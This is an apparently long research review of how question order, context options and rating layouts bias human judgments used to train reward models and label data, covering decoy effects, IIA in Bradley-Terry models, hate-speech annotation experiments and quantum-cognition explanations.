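A project could test whether raters commit the fallacy by randomly assigning them to three groups. One group would answer only "Is this reply both helpful and harmless?", another would judge only helpfulness, and the third would judge only harmlessness. Separate groups prevent raters from adjusting one answer to match another. Detecting a 5-point excess, such as 45% yes to the combined question against 40% yes to "helpful", would take about 1,500 independent ratings in each group.

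The size of the excess could help to choose between the explanations. If 40% find the replies helpful, 90% find them harmless and 45% find them both helpful and harmless, the result is compatible with either the quantum model or noise. If the shares are 10%, 10% and 20%, the quantum model can't account for the result unless it includes response errors, but extra noise for conjunctions could.

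## A third option that changes the choice between two

In a context effect, the preference between two options changes because of the other options on offer. This can happen with a single question, such as "Which response is best?", whereas order effects and conjunction errors involve at least two questions or a question with two parts. Context effects matter when developers ask raters to choose from, or rank, more than two responses.

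Researchers have focused on three context effects. Suppose that response A scores 7 out of 10 for accuracy and 4 for brevity, that response B scores 4 and 7, and that raters who see only these two split evenly. The table gives invented results for three different choices of a third response.

| Third response (accuracy, brevity) | Choose A | Choose B | Choose the third | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
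| None | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| Slightly worse than A on both (6, 3) | 60% | 38% | 2% | Attraction |
| A in other words (7, 4) | 25% | 50% | 25% | Similarity |
| More accurate but very long (10, 1) | 50% | 25% | 25% | Compromise |

In the attraction effect, adding an inferior version of A, called a decoy, makes people choose A more often. In the similarity effect, the third response takes choices mainly from the response it resembles. In the compromise effect, A does better against B because the third response makes A the middle option.

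### Regularity and the ratio rule

Regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot raise another option's share, fails only in the attraction row, where A rises from 50% to 60%. All three effects break a stricter rule, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires the ratio between two options' shares to stay the same whatever else is on offer. A and B start out equal, so under IIA they would have to stay equal.

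The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists assumes IIA. The probability of choosing a response is e^score for that response, divided by the sum of e^score over the whole list. The ratio of A's probability to B's depends only on their two scores, because the sum cancels. Adding a response lowers every existing probability by the same factor, so none can rise. A result that breaks regularity therefore also breaks IIA, but a result can break IIA without breaking regularity.

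In the similarity row, the ratio of A to B falls from 1:1 to 1:2, possibly without anyone changing their mind. Half of the raters may just want accuracy and pick at random between two wordings of the same answer. Fixed tastes could also produce the compromise row, but a quarter of the raters would have to like the longest response best, the shortest second and the middle one least. That is unlikely, so a compromise effect suggests that the list of options has influenced people even when regularity holds.

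*The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes a real case with the same proportions. Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson offered people a cheap camera and a medium-priced one, and half chose each. When they added an expensive camera, about half still chose the medium one, and the rest were split between the other two. The paper calls this a violation of regularity, but no camera's share went up, so the result violates only IIA.

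### From consumer goods to rectangles

The classic demonstration of the attraction effect is a 1982 study of consumer goods by Huber, Payne and Puto. On average, 45% of people chose the target product when there were two options, and 59% chose it after the researchers added a decoy, which violates regularity by 14 points. In a 1972 study of gambles and scholarship candidates, Tversky found a similarity effect that violated IIA but not regularity. An option's share fell from 53% to 42% when he added a third option very similar to its rival. If the third option was as attractive as the rival, IIA would have predicted a fall to 36%.

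Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, collected these figures and tested whether the effects occur only in shopping and similar decisions. They showed students three black rectangles at a time and asked which had the largest area. Two of the rectangles, one tall and one wide, had the same area, and their height and width took the place of price and quality. In the attraction experiment, the third rectangle was a slightly smaller version of one of these two. Each student made 720 choices, a quarter of them easy ones included to check attention.

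The most effective decoy was worse than its target only on the dimension where the target was already weaker. With this decoy, one of the two equal rectangles got 56% of the choices when the decoy resembled it and 45% when the decoy resembled the other. The other rectangle got 51% when the decoy resembled it and 41% when it didn't. Across all three kinds of decoy, the target got 51% of the choices and the other equal rectangle got 46%.

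These results rule out any model that gives each rectangle a fixed strength, including the Bradley-Terry formula for longer lists. One rectangle did better with its own decoy than with the other's, so under such a model its decoy must be the weaker competitor. But the other rectangle did worse with that decoy than with its own, so the same decoy must also be the stronger competitor, which is a contradiction.

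The students never saw the two equal rectangles alone, so the experiment did not test regularity directly, but the percentages still conflict with it. If a third option cannot raise another option's share, students choosing between only the two rectangles would have to pick the first at least 56% of the time and the second at least 51%, which adds up to 107%. The excess is small, and Trueblood and colleagues do not report whether it is larger than chance would produce.

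The other two effects were also small. In the similarity experiment, the dissimilar rectangle was chosen more often, by 37% to 32%. In the compromise experiment, the middle rectangle was chosen more often, by 42% to 40%, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### When the effects vanish or reverse

Context effects are well documented but easy to remove. *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making* (Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, 2021) reviews studies in which presenting the same information in a different layout changed the effects. When a table listed each option in its own row, people showed attraction and compromise effects and a reversed similarity effect. When each option had its own column, they showed a similarity effect, little or no attraction effect and a reversed compromise effect. In studies with rectangles, a decoy led people to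 choose its target more often when all three rectangles stood close together in a line, but usually less often when they formed a triangle.

Describing options with numbers also helps produce the attraction effect, but is not essential. In one study the effect disappeared when researchers replaced a television's picture-quality score with actual pictures of varying haziness. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) cites three papers that found no attraction effect when products came without numerical information, and its own experiment with lotteries found none either. However, Spektor and colleagues mention experiments that found strong attraction effects without numbers.

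Time has a similar influence. People show a similarity effect even when they have only a quarter of a second to choose, whereas attraction and compromise effects grow as people take longer. Spektor and colleagues suggest that people need a much more precise picture of the options to notice that one is worse than another on every attribute than to notice that two are alike.

If this is right, raters who read AI responses as plain text should show similarity effects more reliably than attraction effects. Plain text gives no scores for accuracy or brevity, so a rater may not notice that one long answer is slightly worse than another in every way. Printing automatic scores for accuracy and length beside each response could bring the attraction effect back. Researchers could test this by showing the same two responses plus a weaker version of one or the other, with and without printed scores.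 To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 45% and 56%, they would need about 320 independent choices in each condition compared.

### Accumulated evidence or quantum probability?

In the leading non-quantum explanations, a person's attention moves back and forth between attributes, each option gains or loses support according to how it compares on the current attribute, and the person chooses the first option whose support reaches a threshold. This process directly produces the similarity effect. When a rater is thinking about accuracy, A and its reworded copy both gain support and split the resulting choices, whereas B gains support alone when the rater is thinking about brevity.

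Explaining the attraction and compromise effects requires a further assumption. One model, the leaky competing accumulator, assumes that disadvantages count for more than advantages. To show the consequence, a simplified calculation compares each response in the first table with every other one on both attributes, adds its advantages and subtracts twice its disadvantages.

| Responses on offer | Total for A | Total for B | Total for the third |
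|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −3 | −3 | – |
| A, B and the decoy (6, 3) | −1 | −3 | −10 |
| A, B and the extreme response (10, 1) | −6 | −9 | −9 |

A and B are tied when compared alone, but adding the third response puts A ahead in both cases. If disadvantages counted only once, A and B would stay tied.

Trueblood and colleagues object that loss aversion, the usual reason for weighting disadvantages more heavily, makes little sense for rectangles, because nobody gains or loses anything from their height. They prefer multialternative decision field theory, which Busemeyer helped develop in 2001, before his work on quantum models of question order. In that theory, similar options reduce each other's support. A decoy that keeps losing to A builds up negative support, which reverses the effect and increases support for A.

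Not every classical model can produce all three effects. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) studies a model that adds up an option's ranks on each attribute, and finds that it allows the attraction effect but not the compromise effect. Suppose first place on an attribute earns 3 points, second place 2 and third place 1. The middle option is second on every attribute, so it averages 2 points whatever the weights. The two extreme options' averages add up to 4, so at least one of them is always 2 or more, and the middle option can never beat both.

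The projection model does not explain these effects without extra assumptions either. If a third response only takes dimensions away from the subspaces for A and B, the belief vector's projection onto A's subspace cannot get longer. A's share then cannot rise, so the model obeys regularity just as a classical one does. To produce an attraction effect, the modeler has to assume that reading the decoy moves the belief vector or rotates the subspaces, by an amount the quantum rules do not specify.

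Yukalov and Sornette (2016), in *Inconclusive quantum measurements and decisions under uncertainty*, predict the size of the decoy effect by adding an interference term, with an average size of 25 percentage points, to each option's ordinary share. When people chose between two microwave ovens, 40% preferred the better and more expensive one. The model therefore predicts that a decoy that draws attention to quality will raise that oven's share to 65%. The observed share was 61%, excluding people who chose the decoy. For female frogs choosing between two mating calls, the model predicted a rise from 35% to 60%, and the experimenters observed 60%.

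Two close matches are encouraging, but the shift cannot be the same everywhere. In the rectangle experiment, moving the decoy from one side to the other should change a share by 50 points (from 25 down to 25 up), but the shares changed by only 10 or 11. The quantum rules also don't give the direction of the shift, which comes from the psychological idea that a decoy draws attention to a quality. The derivation of the 25 points seems to contain a slip. In it, the interference term is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but the average size of such a number is 1/2, not 1/4. An average of 1/2 would make the shift 50 points and put the better oven at 90%. Yukalov and Sornette do, however, refer to earlier derivations of the 25-point figure.

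Other quantum models have hardly addressed the three effects. Pothos and Busemeyer's review of quantum cognition has no section on them. In a conference abstract, Busemeyer and his coauthors note that quantum walks, which describe how a preference changes over time, had been applied only to choices between two options, and they propose extending them to more than two. In *An overview of the quantum cognition research programme*, Pothos, Trueblood and colleagues accept that some findings may fit neither classical nor quantum probability.

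Models of accumulating evidence therefore have the stronger record. They explain all three effects with one set of mechanisms. Hancock, Hess and colleagues tested two of them on real-world choices, and both fitted the data and predicted new choices better than standard choice models did. However, according to the abstract of *Competing theories of multi-alternative, multiattribute preferential choice*, researchers rarely put such models to rigorous quantitative tests. Spektor and colleagues also point out that the models cannot explain why swapping the rows and columns of a table reverses an effect.

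### How a list can reverse a reward model

The similarity effect can damage a reward model even if every rater has fixed and sensible preferences. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the example of three guesses at a person's favorite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of all people prefer dogs, half should choose "dog" whether or not "feline" is on the list. A model that assumes IIA and gives all three words equal scores predicts that only a third will choose "dog".

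The same assumption can make the less popular kind of answer look better. Suppose 60% of raters prefer informative answers and 40% prefer concise ones, and the list contains two equally good informative answers and one concise answer. The informative answers get 30% of the choices each and the concise one gets 40%. To reproduce these shares, the reward model must score the concise answer higher than each informative one by ln(.4/.3), or about 0.29. If raters had seen one answer of each kind, the informative answer would have scored higher by ln(.6/.4), or about 0.41.

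Xu and colleagues demonstrated the reversal with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually answered only "no", while GPT-4 also explained who Oppenheimer was. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. When each list held one response from each model, the trained reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. When each list held one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses, the reward model's accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the GPT-3.5 responses higher.

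The simulated raters chose an informative GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both formats, so their tastes had not changed. But three informative responses now shared that 70%, so each got about 23%, while the single concise response got 30%. Under IIA, adding two informative responses should have cut the concise response's share from 30% to 12.5%. It stayed at 30%, so the reward model treated the concise response as unusually good.

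The experiment used one prompt and no human raters, so it shows how the formula handles such choices but not how often people make them. Under the formula, when there are three interchangeable responses of the popular kind and one of the other, the scores reverse if the popular kind has less than 75% support. With two of the popular kind and one of the other, the threshold is 67%, so the same simulated raters would not have reversed the scores.

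Developers are likely to encounter such lists because a language model often produces several versions of its most probable answer. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations, 60% of people preferred the kind of response that the model already wrote 80% of the time. Training on pairs made the model write that kind almost exclusively, but training on longer lists made it switch to the kind that only 40% preferred.

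### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert each choice from a list into several pairs, but they don't test this. Whether it helps depends on what raters record. In the earlier list of two informative answers and one concise answer, a rater who marks only the best answer produces two pairs, in which the winner beats each of the others. The first informative answer therefore beats the concise one for the 30% of raters who chose it and loses for the 40% who chose the concise one. The remaining 30% chose the other informative answer, so they provide no comparison between the first informative answer and the concise one. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs gives the concise answer the same false advantage of 0.29.

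Full rankings avoid this problem. The 60% who prefer informative answers rank both of them above the concise one, so each wins 60% of its pairs against the concise one, as it should.

A full ranking does not remove attraction or compromise effects, because raters judge each pair in the context of the whole list. If a decoy leads some raters to place A above B, the dataset records "A beats B" with no sign that a third response was present. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36, all from one rater looking at one list. Asking more raters to rank the same list makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

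A third response can affect the result even when raters compare only two at a time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates training on artificial preferences among responses R, B and G. With only R and B in the data, the trained model almost always produced B, which the majority preferred. When the data also included G, it almost always produced R. This can happen without any change in raters' preferences. Suppose B beats R 55% of the time and beats G 55% of the time, while R beats G 90% of the time. If raters judge each pair equally often, R wins the most comparisons overall, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it the highest score even though B beats it head to head.

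One possible remedy is to model the context. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) develops machine-learning methods in which an option's appeal can depend on the other options in the set. But a chatbot's user normally sees one response, so developers would still have to decide which context the final score should represent.

Limiting the list's influence during data collection is simpler. Removing near-duplicates before raters see the list reduces the similarity effect. Varying the other responses shown with A and B keeps one decoy from favoring the same response every time. Developers should also save the whole list, including its layout, with every pair they extract. They can then show new raters a random sample of those pairs without the rest of the list and check whether A still beats B as often.

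## Hate speech and search relevance: labels collected in two orders

People who label training data often answer two questions about an item before moving to the next, so the order of the questions and the order of the items could both affect their answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase for the effect of such design choices on labels and on the models trained with them. They studied it with two yes-or-no questions about tweets: does the tweet contain hate speech, and does it contain offensive language?

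The researchers recruited 917 raters in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each rater read definitions and examples, then labeled up to 50 tweets in one of five randomly assigned layouts. Three raters judged each of the 3,000 tweets in each layout, for about 9,000 judgments per layout.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
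| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Layout A let raters select hate speech, offensive language or both, or indicate that neither applied. It produced the fewest labels of both kinds, and it is probably the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. Kern and colleagues suggest that some raters selected one label and moved on, or that seeing the categories side by side made them focus on the differences. The hate speech button always came first, so its position may also have affected the labels. The researchers wished they had included a version with the buttons reversed.

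### Question order or tiredness?

Layouts B and C give the cleanest test of question order, because they differ only in which question about a tweet comes first. The share of tweets that raters labeled as hate speech was 1.4 percentage points lower when the hate speech question came second. The share they labeled as offensive hardly changed.

Even the 1.4-point difference is uncertain. Kern and colleagues report a t-statistic of 5.93, and anything above about 2 counts as significant. But the published percentages give only about 2.1 if all the labels are independent. The true value is unlikely to be near 5.93, though it could be somewhat higher than 2.1 because both groups judged the same tweets, or lower because each rater supplied up to 50 labels.

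Layouts D and E differ more. Offensive labels were 4.6 points less common when raters assigned them in the second pass, and hate speech labels were 1.7 points less common. But by the second pass, raters had already judged 50 tweets and were reading the same ones again. Kern and colleagues suspect that fatigue and boredom caused the drop, but they did not test this. The comparison with B and C supports their explanation. If answering the hate speech question made people less willing to call a tweet offensive, the effect should be at least as strong when the question about offensive language follows immediately, as it did in layout B, but the share of offensive labels did not fall there.

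The order of the two questions does not explain another difference. D produced 3.9 points more hate speech labels than B, although raters in both judged a tweet for hate speech before judging it for offensive language. One possible reason is that raters in B soon learned that a question about offensiveness would follow, so they labeled merely rude tweets as offensive instead of as hate speech.

### Models trained on each layout

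Kern and colleagues then trained separate versions of BERT, a language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each layout. They used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing, and averaged the results of ten training runs. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases.

The models were all tested on labels from the five layouts combined. Their accuracy ranged from 77.2% (layout A) to 80.2% (C) for offensive language, and from 68.1% (C) to 70.4% (B) for hate speech. Reversing two questions, the change between layouts B and C, was associated with a 2.3-point difference in accuracy on hate speech. However, the ten runs for each layout used the same labels, so they capture the randomness of training but not the variation from which three people judged each tweet. A different group of raters using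 layout B might have produced a model that differed from the first as much as the layout C model did.

The models did not perform better on test labels collected with the same layout as their training labels. They should have done so if models trained on different layouts had learned different concepts of hate speech.

The agreement figures also lack a baseline. Kern and colleagues took the majority label for each tweet in each layout and compared layouts using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was between .63 and .74 for offensive language and between .48 and .60 for hate speech. Two groups of three raters would often disagree even if they used the same layout, because a majority of only three people is unstable. The experiment had only one group per layout for each tweet, so we can't tell from it how much of the disagreement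 is due to layout. The models' predictions of hate speech agreed more closely, at .75 to .84, probably because training on thousands of labels averages out individual raters' quirks.

### An earlier experiment with a filter question

In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) described an experiment with much larger order effects. According to Kern and colleagues' summary, raters labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. Kern and colleagues add that the "converse" was true when the order was switched, which suggests that offensive labels were also more common when that question came first. But the figures they give for offensive language are 33.8% when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second.

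*Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, a set of slides by Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), describes a study in which 1,007 raters each labeled 20 tweets. Some raters were asked first whether a tweet contained hate speech, and were asked about offensive language only if they said no. Others were asked first about offensive language, and were asked about hate speech only if they said yes. Each tweet therefore ended up in one of three categories: hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neither.

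If the published percentages refer to these categories, 33.8% and 35.4% are the shares of tweets judged offensive but not hateful. The total share judged offensive when the offensive language question came first would then be 33.8% plus 39.3%, or 73.1%. The other order has no comparable figure, because raters who said yes to hate speech never saw the offensive language question.

The filter also makes the 7.3-point drop in hate speech labels hard to interpret. A rater who found a tweet hateful but politely worded, and therefore said it was not offensive, had no chance to call it hateful. Raters may also have learned which answer let them skip the second question. When hate speech came first, that answer was yes, and when offensive language came first, it was no. Both shortcuts would make hate speech labels more common when hate speech came first. In Kern and colleagues' later experiment,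 where everyone had to answer both questions, the difference was only 1.4 points.

### The influence of earlier items

The 2022 experiment also varied the order of the tweets. Raters called a middle group of tweets hateful 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets, but 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. This 18-point contrast effect is far larger than the effect of question order in layouts B and C.

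In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck, Eckman and colleagues looked for a gradual change in labels over the 50 tweets in each batch of Kern and colleagues' data. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive. The decline was statistically significant in five of the ten combinations of layout and label. Beck calls the effect small in his dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025). Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom is the most likely cause but could not test this.

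If this decline continued into a second pass, offensive labels would be about 4.5 points less common in that pass than in the first, almost exactly the 4.6-point difference between layouts D and E. For hate speech, the same calculation gives 2.9 points, and the observed difference is 1.7. Tiredness could therefore explain the whole difference without any question-order effect. However, the share of offensive labels barely fell during the second pass of layout D, which doesn't fit a steady decline.

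The decline is also uncertain because all 15 raters of a tweet saw it at the same place in the batch. If harsher tweets came early, the labels would show a decline even if raters judged the same way throughout. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of randomization could explain the result. Their published margins of error match a calculation that treats all 44,550 judgments as independent, although there were only 3,000 placements of tweets. Agreement between layouts suggests that differences among tweets account for roughly 30% of the variation in hate speech labels and 45% in offensive language labels. After adjusting the margins of error with these estimates, the decline in hate speech labels is no longer significant, and the decline in offensive language labels is barely significant.

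Anyone could check this with the public dataset, which includes the labels that three other people gave each tweet in an earlier project. If tweets in early positions also received more hate speech labels in that project, their placement explains at least part of the decline.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined the influence of the item immediately before. They compared raters' answers with expert labels or, for translations, with the average score from many raters, and tested whether the previous answer explained some of the remaining differences. The direction of the effect depended on the task:

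- **Which of two events happened first?** Reasonably accurate raters tended to avoid repeating their previous answer. If they had a 50% chance of giving an answer after the opposite one, the chance fell to about 36% after the same one.
- **Does one sentence follow from another?** The same tendency was weaker, with a fall from 50% to about 46%.
- **How good is this translation, from 0 to 100?** Scores moved toward the previous score. Translations that followed a high-scoring one received scores 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one.

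Avoiding repetition could be a contrast effect or the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a run of one answer to end. In the translation task, good raters' dependence on the previous score fell by about two-thirds between the first and last third of a 100-item session, perhaps because they had learned to use the scale. A fourth task, rating emotions in headlines, showed no effect among good raters. Each headline required several ratings, so the previous rating of the same emotion was several answers back.

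Averaging the scores of 15 raters per translation reduced the gap only from 0.18 to 0.12, because all of them saw the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend a different random order for each rater, so that the order effects vary between raters and average out. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) give the same advice in their course *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*.

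A classical measurement model shows why this works. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides a label into the item's true value and three kinds of error, which come from the item's difficulty, the rater's stable habits and the rater's situation at the time. If everyone reads a mild tweet just after a vicious one, the resulting error is the same for all of them and looks like a property of the mild tweet. Varying the order makes that error part of the situational noise. The model doesn't require quantum probability, but it can separate situational error from error due to the item only if the project varied the order.

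Recent evidence on item order is mixed and mostly comes from a few raters. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) asked two raters to score 250 texts again after four months. One said that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and rated the next text as more objective. This would be a contrast effect, but it is based only on the rater's own account.

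*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied contrasting phrases such as "rather than" in research papers and had two raters label whether examples were annoying. One rater's share of "annoying" labels stayed flat after the first fifth of the session. The other's rose from 5.6% to 10.0% for papers from 2026, but the rise happened between two batches labeled on different days, with no trend within either batch. On 80 hidden repeats, the raters repeated their own earlier labels 61 and 67 times. A gradual decline like the one in the tweet data therefore doesn't always occur, and a change between days can look like a gradual change.

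Kern and colleagues left open whether language models that label data are also sensitive to the layout of a task. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that they are. Reordering eight criteria for judging business ventures significantly changed GPT-5's scores on five of them and the older GPT-4o's scores on all eight, so replacing human raters with these models would not have removed the problem.

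### Quantum models of search relevance

Companies train and evaluate search engines with people's judgments of whether a document is relevant to a query. Relevance has several aspects, such as whether a page is on topic and whether it is credible, and some researchers think questions about these aspects are incompatible in the quantum sense.

Bruza and Chang (2014), in *Perceptions of document relevance*, tested whether question order affects relevance judgments. They gave Amazon Mechanical Turk workers five search queries, each with a short Google summary. One group judged whether the summary was on topic and then judged a second quality, while another group answered in the reverse order. The second quality depended on the query. For example, it was credibility for emerging technology and ease of understanding for arthritis treatments. Where order changed the answers, they tested the QQ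 equality by comparing, between the two orders, the share of people whose two answers differed. They report "some evidence of incompatibility".

Bruza and Chang's choice of summaries favored this result, because they tried ten summaries per query in a pilot study and kept the one that came closest to satisfying the equality. The bias is probably modest, since the main experiment used new participants and the pilot had only 8 to 10 people in each order. With groups that small, chance alone typically produces a gap of more than 20 points, so the chosen summary came closest mostly by chance. A more basic problem is that they treat an order effect combined with the equality as validating the quantum model, although classical copying and reversing can produce both.

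*Exploration of Quantum Interference in Document Relevance Judgement Discrepancy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) varied the order of the documents instead of the order of the questions. Two groups judged the same documents for the same query in different orders. For most queries, the judgments showed order effects and violated the law of total probability. The QQ equality held for some queries but failed for others with clear order effects. The researchers attribute the failures to a more complex context than the quantum model assumes.

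Their explanation is reasonable, because the second document gives readers new information before they judge it, as the background sentences did in the baseball poll. The researchers also suggest that a reader who knows little about a topic may learn enough from one document to judge the next differently. The violations of the law of total probability add little evidence, because they come from comparing separate groups, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment.

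Later work looked for order effects in search logs and in new experiments. *Investigating Order Effects in Multidimensional Relevance Judgment using Query Logs* (Uprety and Song, 2018) identified a small set of queries that order effects might explain. According to *A Survey of Quantum Theory Inspired Approaches to Information Retrieval* (2020), this is only a possible explanation. A search log doesn't record whether someone considered topic or credibility first, so the order is an assumption.

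Asking people directly avoids that problem. *Modelling Dynamic Interactions between Relevance Dimensions* (2019) adapted the Stern-Gerlach experiment, in which physicists send particles through a series of magnets and find that measuring one property can disturb another. It replaced the magnets with questions about different aspects of a document. Uprety, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) extended this design in *Quantum-Like Structure in Multidimensional Relevance Judgements*, a crowdsourced study that compares a quantum model with a Bayesian one. They present a violation of Kolmogorov's axioms as "proof of the quantum-like structure".

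That conclusion is too strong. Classical models in which answering changes the state of mind can also produce such a violation, and outperforming one Bayesian model does not rule out the others.

### A possible QQ test on the tweet data

The tweet experiment is much larger than these relevance studies, and its raters answered the same two questions in opposite orders in layouts B and C. The test requires each rater's two answers for each tweet. The table's percentages are not enough because they don't show how often the same person gave both labels.

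The two labels' shares add up to 88.4% in layout B and 86.7% in layout C. Subtracting twice the share of judgments with both labels from each sum gives the share with exactly one label. The equality therefore holds only if raters gave both labels about 0.85 percentage points more often when the hate speech question came first.

The public dataset, *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, records each rater's layout and both labels for every tweet, so anyone could do the calculation, but no published study appears to have done it. Layouts A, D and E are unsuitable for this test because A shows both labels at once, and D and E put dozens of other tweets between the two answers. The 2022 data are also unsuitable because the filter meant many raters answered only one question.

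With about 9,000 judgments in each order, the test would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a violation of 2 points if all judgments were independent. If stable differences between raters account for 10% of the variation, the violation would have to be about 5 points for the test to have the same chance of detecting it.

Interpreting the result would be harder, because the quantum model requires that both groups start from the same mix of belief vectors and that only the first answer changes them. This is plausible for a rater's first tweet. By the second tweet, one group has just answered a question about offensive language and the other a question about hate speech, so their states of mind may already differ. Raters also know by then that both questions are coming and can consider them together, which might make the questions compatible. After 50 tweets, they may be tired or have settled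 into a routine.

The instructions are also inconsistent. They define offensive language as language that "does not meet the requirements of hate speech", but give an example of a tweet that contains both. A rater who takes the definition literally and has just said yes to hate speech will say no to offensive language, but a rater who has already called the tweet offensive may still say yes to hate speech. Raters would then apply both labels to a tweet more often when offensive language comes first, contrary to the equality. Such a violation would come from the wording of the definition and would be weak evidence about quantum probability.

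Using only each rater's first tweet would remove the influence of earlier tweets, but it would leave about 180 people in each order, enough to reliably detect only violations of 14 points or more. Comparing early and late tweets would make better use of the existing data. If the equality holds at the start of a batch and fails later, earlier tweets or fatigue are the likely cause. A new experiment with one tweet per rater and a consistent definition would need about 4,100 people in each order to detect a 3-point violation.

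## Judging after choosing: advertisements, court cases and swapped chatbot answers

Raters often have to say which of two responses is better, why, and how good each one is. Each answer may affect the next. Question-order experiments cannot isolate the effect of giving an answer, because reversing two questions also changes what people have read and thought about before the second one. White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014), in *Sometimes it does hurt to ask*, kept the order fixed and varied only whether people rated the first item or just looked at it.

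The participants, students at Swansea University, saw pairs of invented advertisements, one with a pleasant picture and one with an unpleasant one. They rated how the second advertisement made them feel, from 1 (very unhappy) to 9 (very happy). Each student saw every pair twice, once rating both advertisements and once rating only the second.

### The predicted contrast

In the quantum model, "positive" and "negative" feelings are two perpendicular lines. A pleasant advertisement puts the belief vector near the "positive" line, and an unpleasant one then turns the vector by a fixed angle toward "negative". If people rate the pleasant advertisement before seeing the unpleasant one, the vector jumps onto the "positive" line and turns from there.

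Suppose the vector starts 20 degrees to the left of the "positive" line and the unpleasant advertisement turns it 60 degrees to the right. Without a first rating, it ends 40 degrees past the line, and the chance of a positive answer is cos² 40°, or 59%. A positive first rating moves the vector onto the line, so it ends 60 degrees past it, and the chance falls to 25%. This ignores the small chance that someone dislikes the pleasant advertisement. Rating a pleasant advertisement should therefore make the next, unpleasant one look worse. By the same reasoning, rating an unpleasant advertisement should make the next, pleasant one look better.

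The direction of this effect depends on White and colleagues' assumption that the second advertisement turns the vector in the same direction as the first rating does. The line for "negative" extends both ways, so turning the vector 60 degrees to the left would also bring it closer to "negative". It would then end 80 degrees from "positive" without the first rating and 60 degrees with it, so the first rating would raise the chance of a positive answer from 3% to 25%. The quantum rules require a rating to change an undecided state of mind, but they don't determine whether the next judgment becomes more or less extreme.

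White, Barqué-Duran and Pothos (2016), in *An investigation of a quantum probability model for the constructive effect*, repeated the experiment with equal viewing times and then with photographs of celebrities, whom students rated for trustworthiness. The table shows the average rating of the second item when students had only seen the first item and when they had also rated it.

| Experiment | Students analyzed | Negative item second: first seen → first rated | Positive item second: first seen → first rated |
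|---|---|---|---|
| Second advertisement showed both pictures | 50 | 4.34 → 4.04 | 4.60 → 4.94 |
| One picture in each advertisement | 20 | 4.36 → 3.81 | 5.60 → 6.63 |
| New pictures | 41 | 2.60 → 2.43 | 5.52 → 6.29 |
| Equal viewing time | 23 | 3.77 → 3.34 | 6.07 → 6.76 |
| Trustworthiness of celebrities | 52 | 4.54 → 4.36 | 5.85 → 6.02 |

All ten differences go in the predicted direction, by between 0.2 and 1 point, but the evidence for some is thin. The fall from 2.60 to 2.43 just misses the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided test, although the 2014 paper counts it as significant. In another experiment, 36 students could answer only "happy" or "unhappy". Rating the first advertisement raised the share who were happy with a pleasant second one from 86% to 93%. For an unpleasant second one, the share fell from 23% to 18%, a drop that could be chance.

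### Other reasons for the contrast

An ordinary order effect cannot explain these results, because the order never changed. Extra viewing time is also an unlikely cause, because the effect persisted when students saw the first advertisement for 8.3 seconds whether or not they rated it. Even with equal viewing time, though, asking for a rating directs attention to how a picture feels, which could sharpen the contrast with the next one. White and colleagues accept that a model of attention or memory could produce the effect. They prefer the quantum account because in it a judgment must change the state of mind, whereas in other accounts that change is optional.

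People may also use their first number as a reference point. Someone who has just given a pleasant picture a 7 may want to rate the unpleasant one well below that. To test a version of this idea, White and colleagues showed some students a random number and presented it as another participant's rating of the first advertisement. The number did not correlate with the students' ratings of the second advertisement.

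We can't infer much from that result about ratings that people choose themselves. Among the 41 students in the same experiment, those who rated the pleasant advertisement higher tended to rate the unpleasant one lower, with a correlation of −.36. The paper reports this correlation as non-significant, but by a standard calculation it is significant for a sample of that size. Students may have contrasted the second picture with their first rating, or some may just use the ends of the scale more than others.

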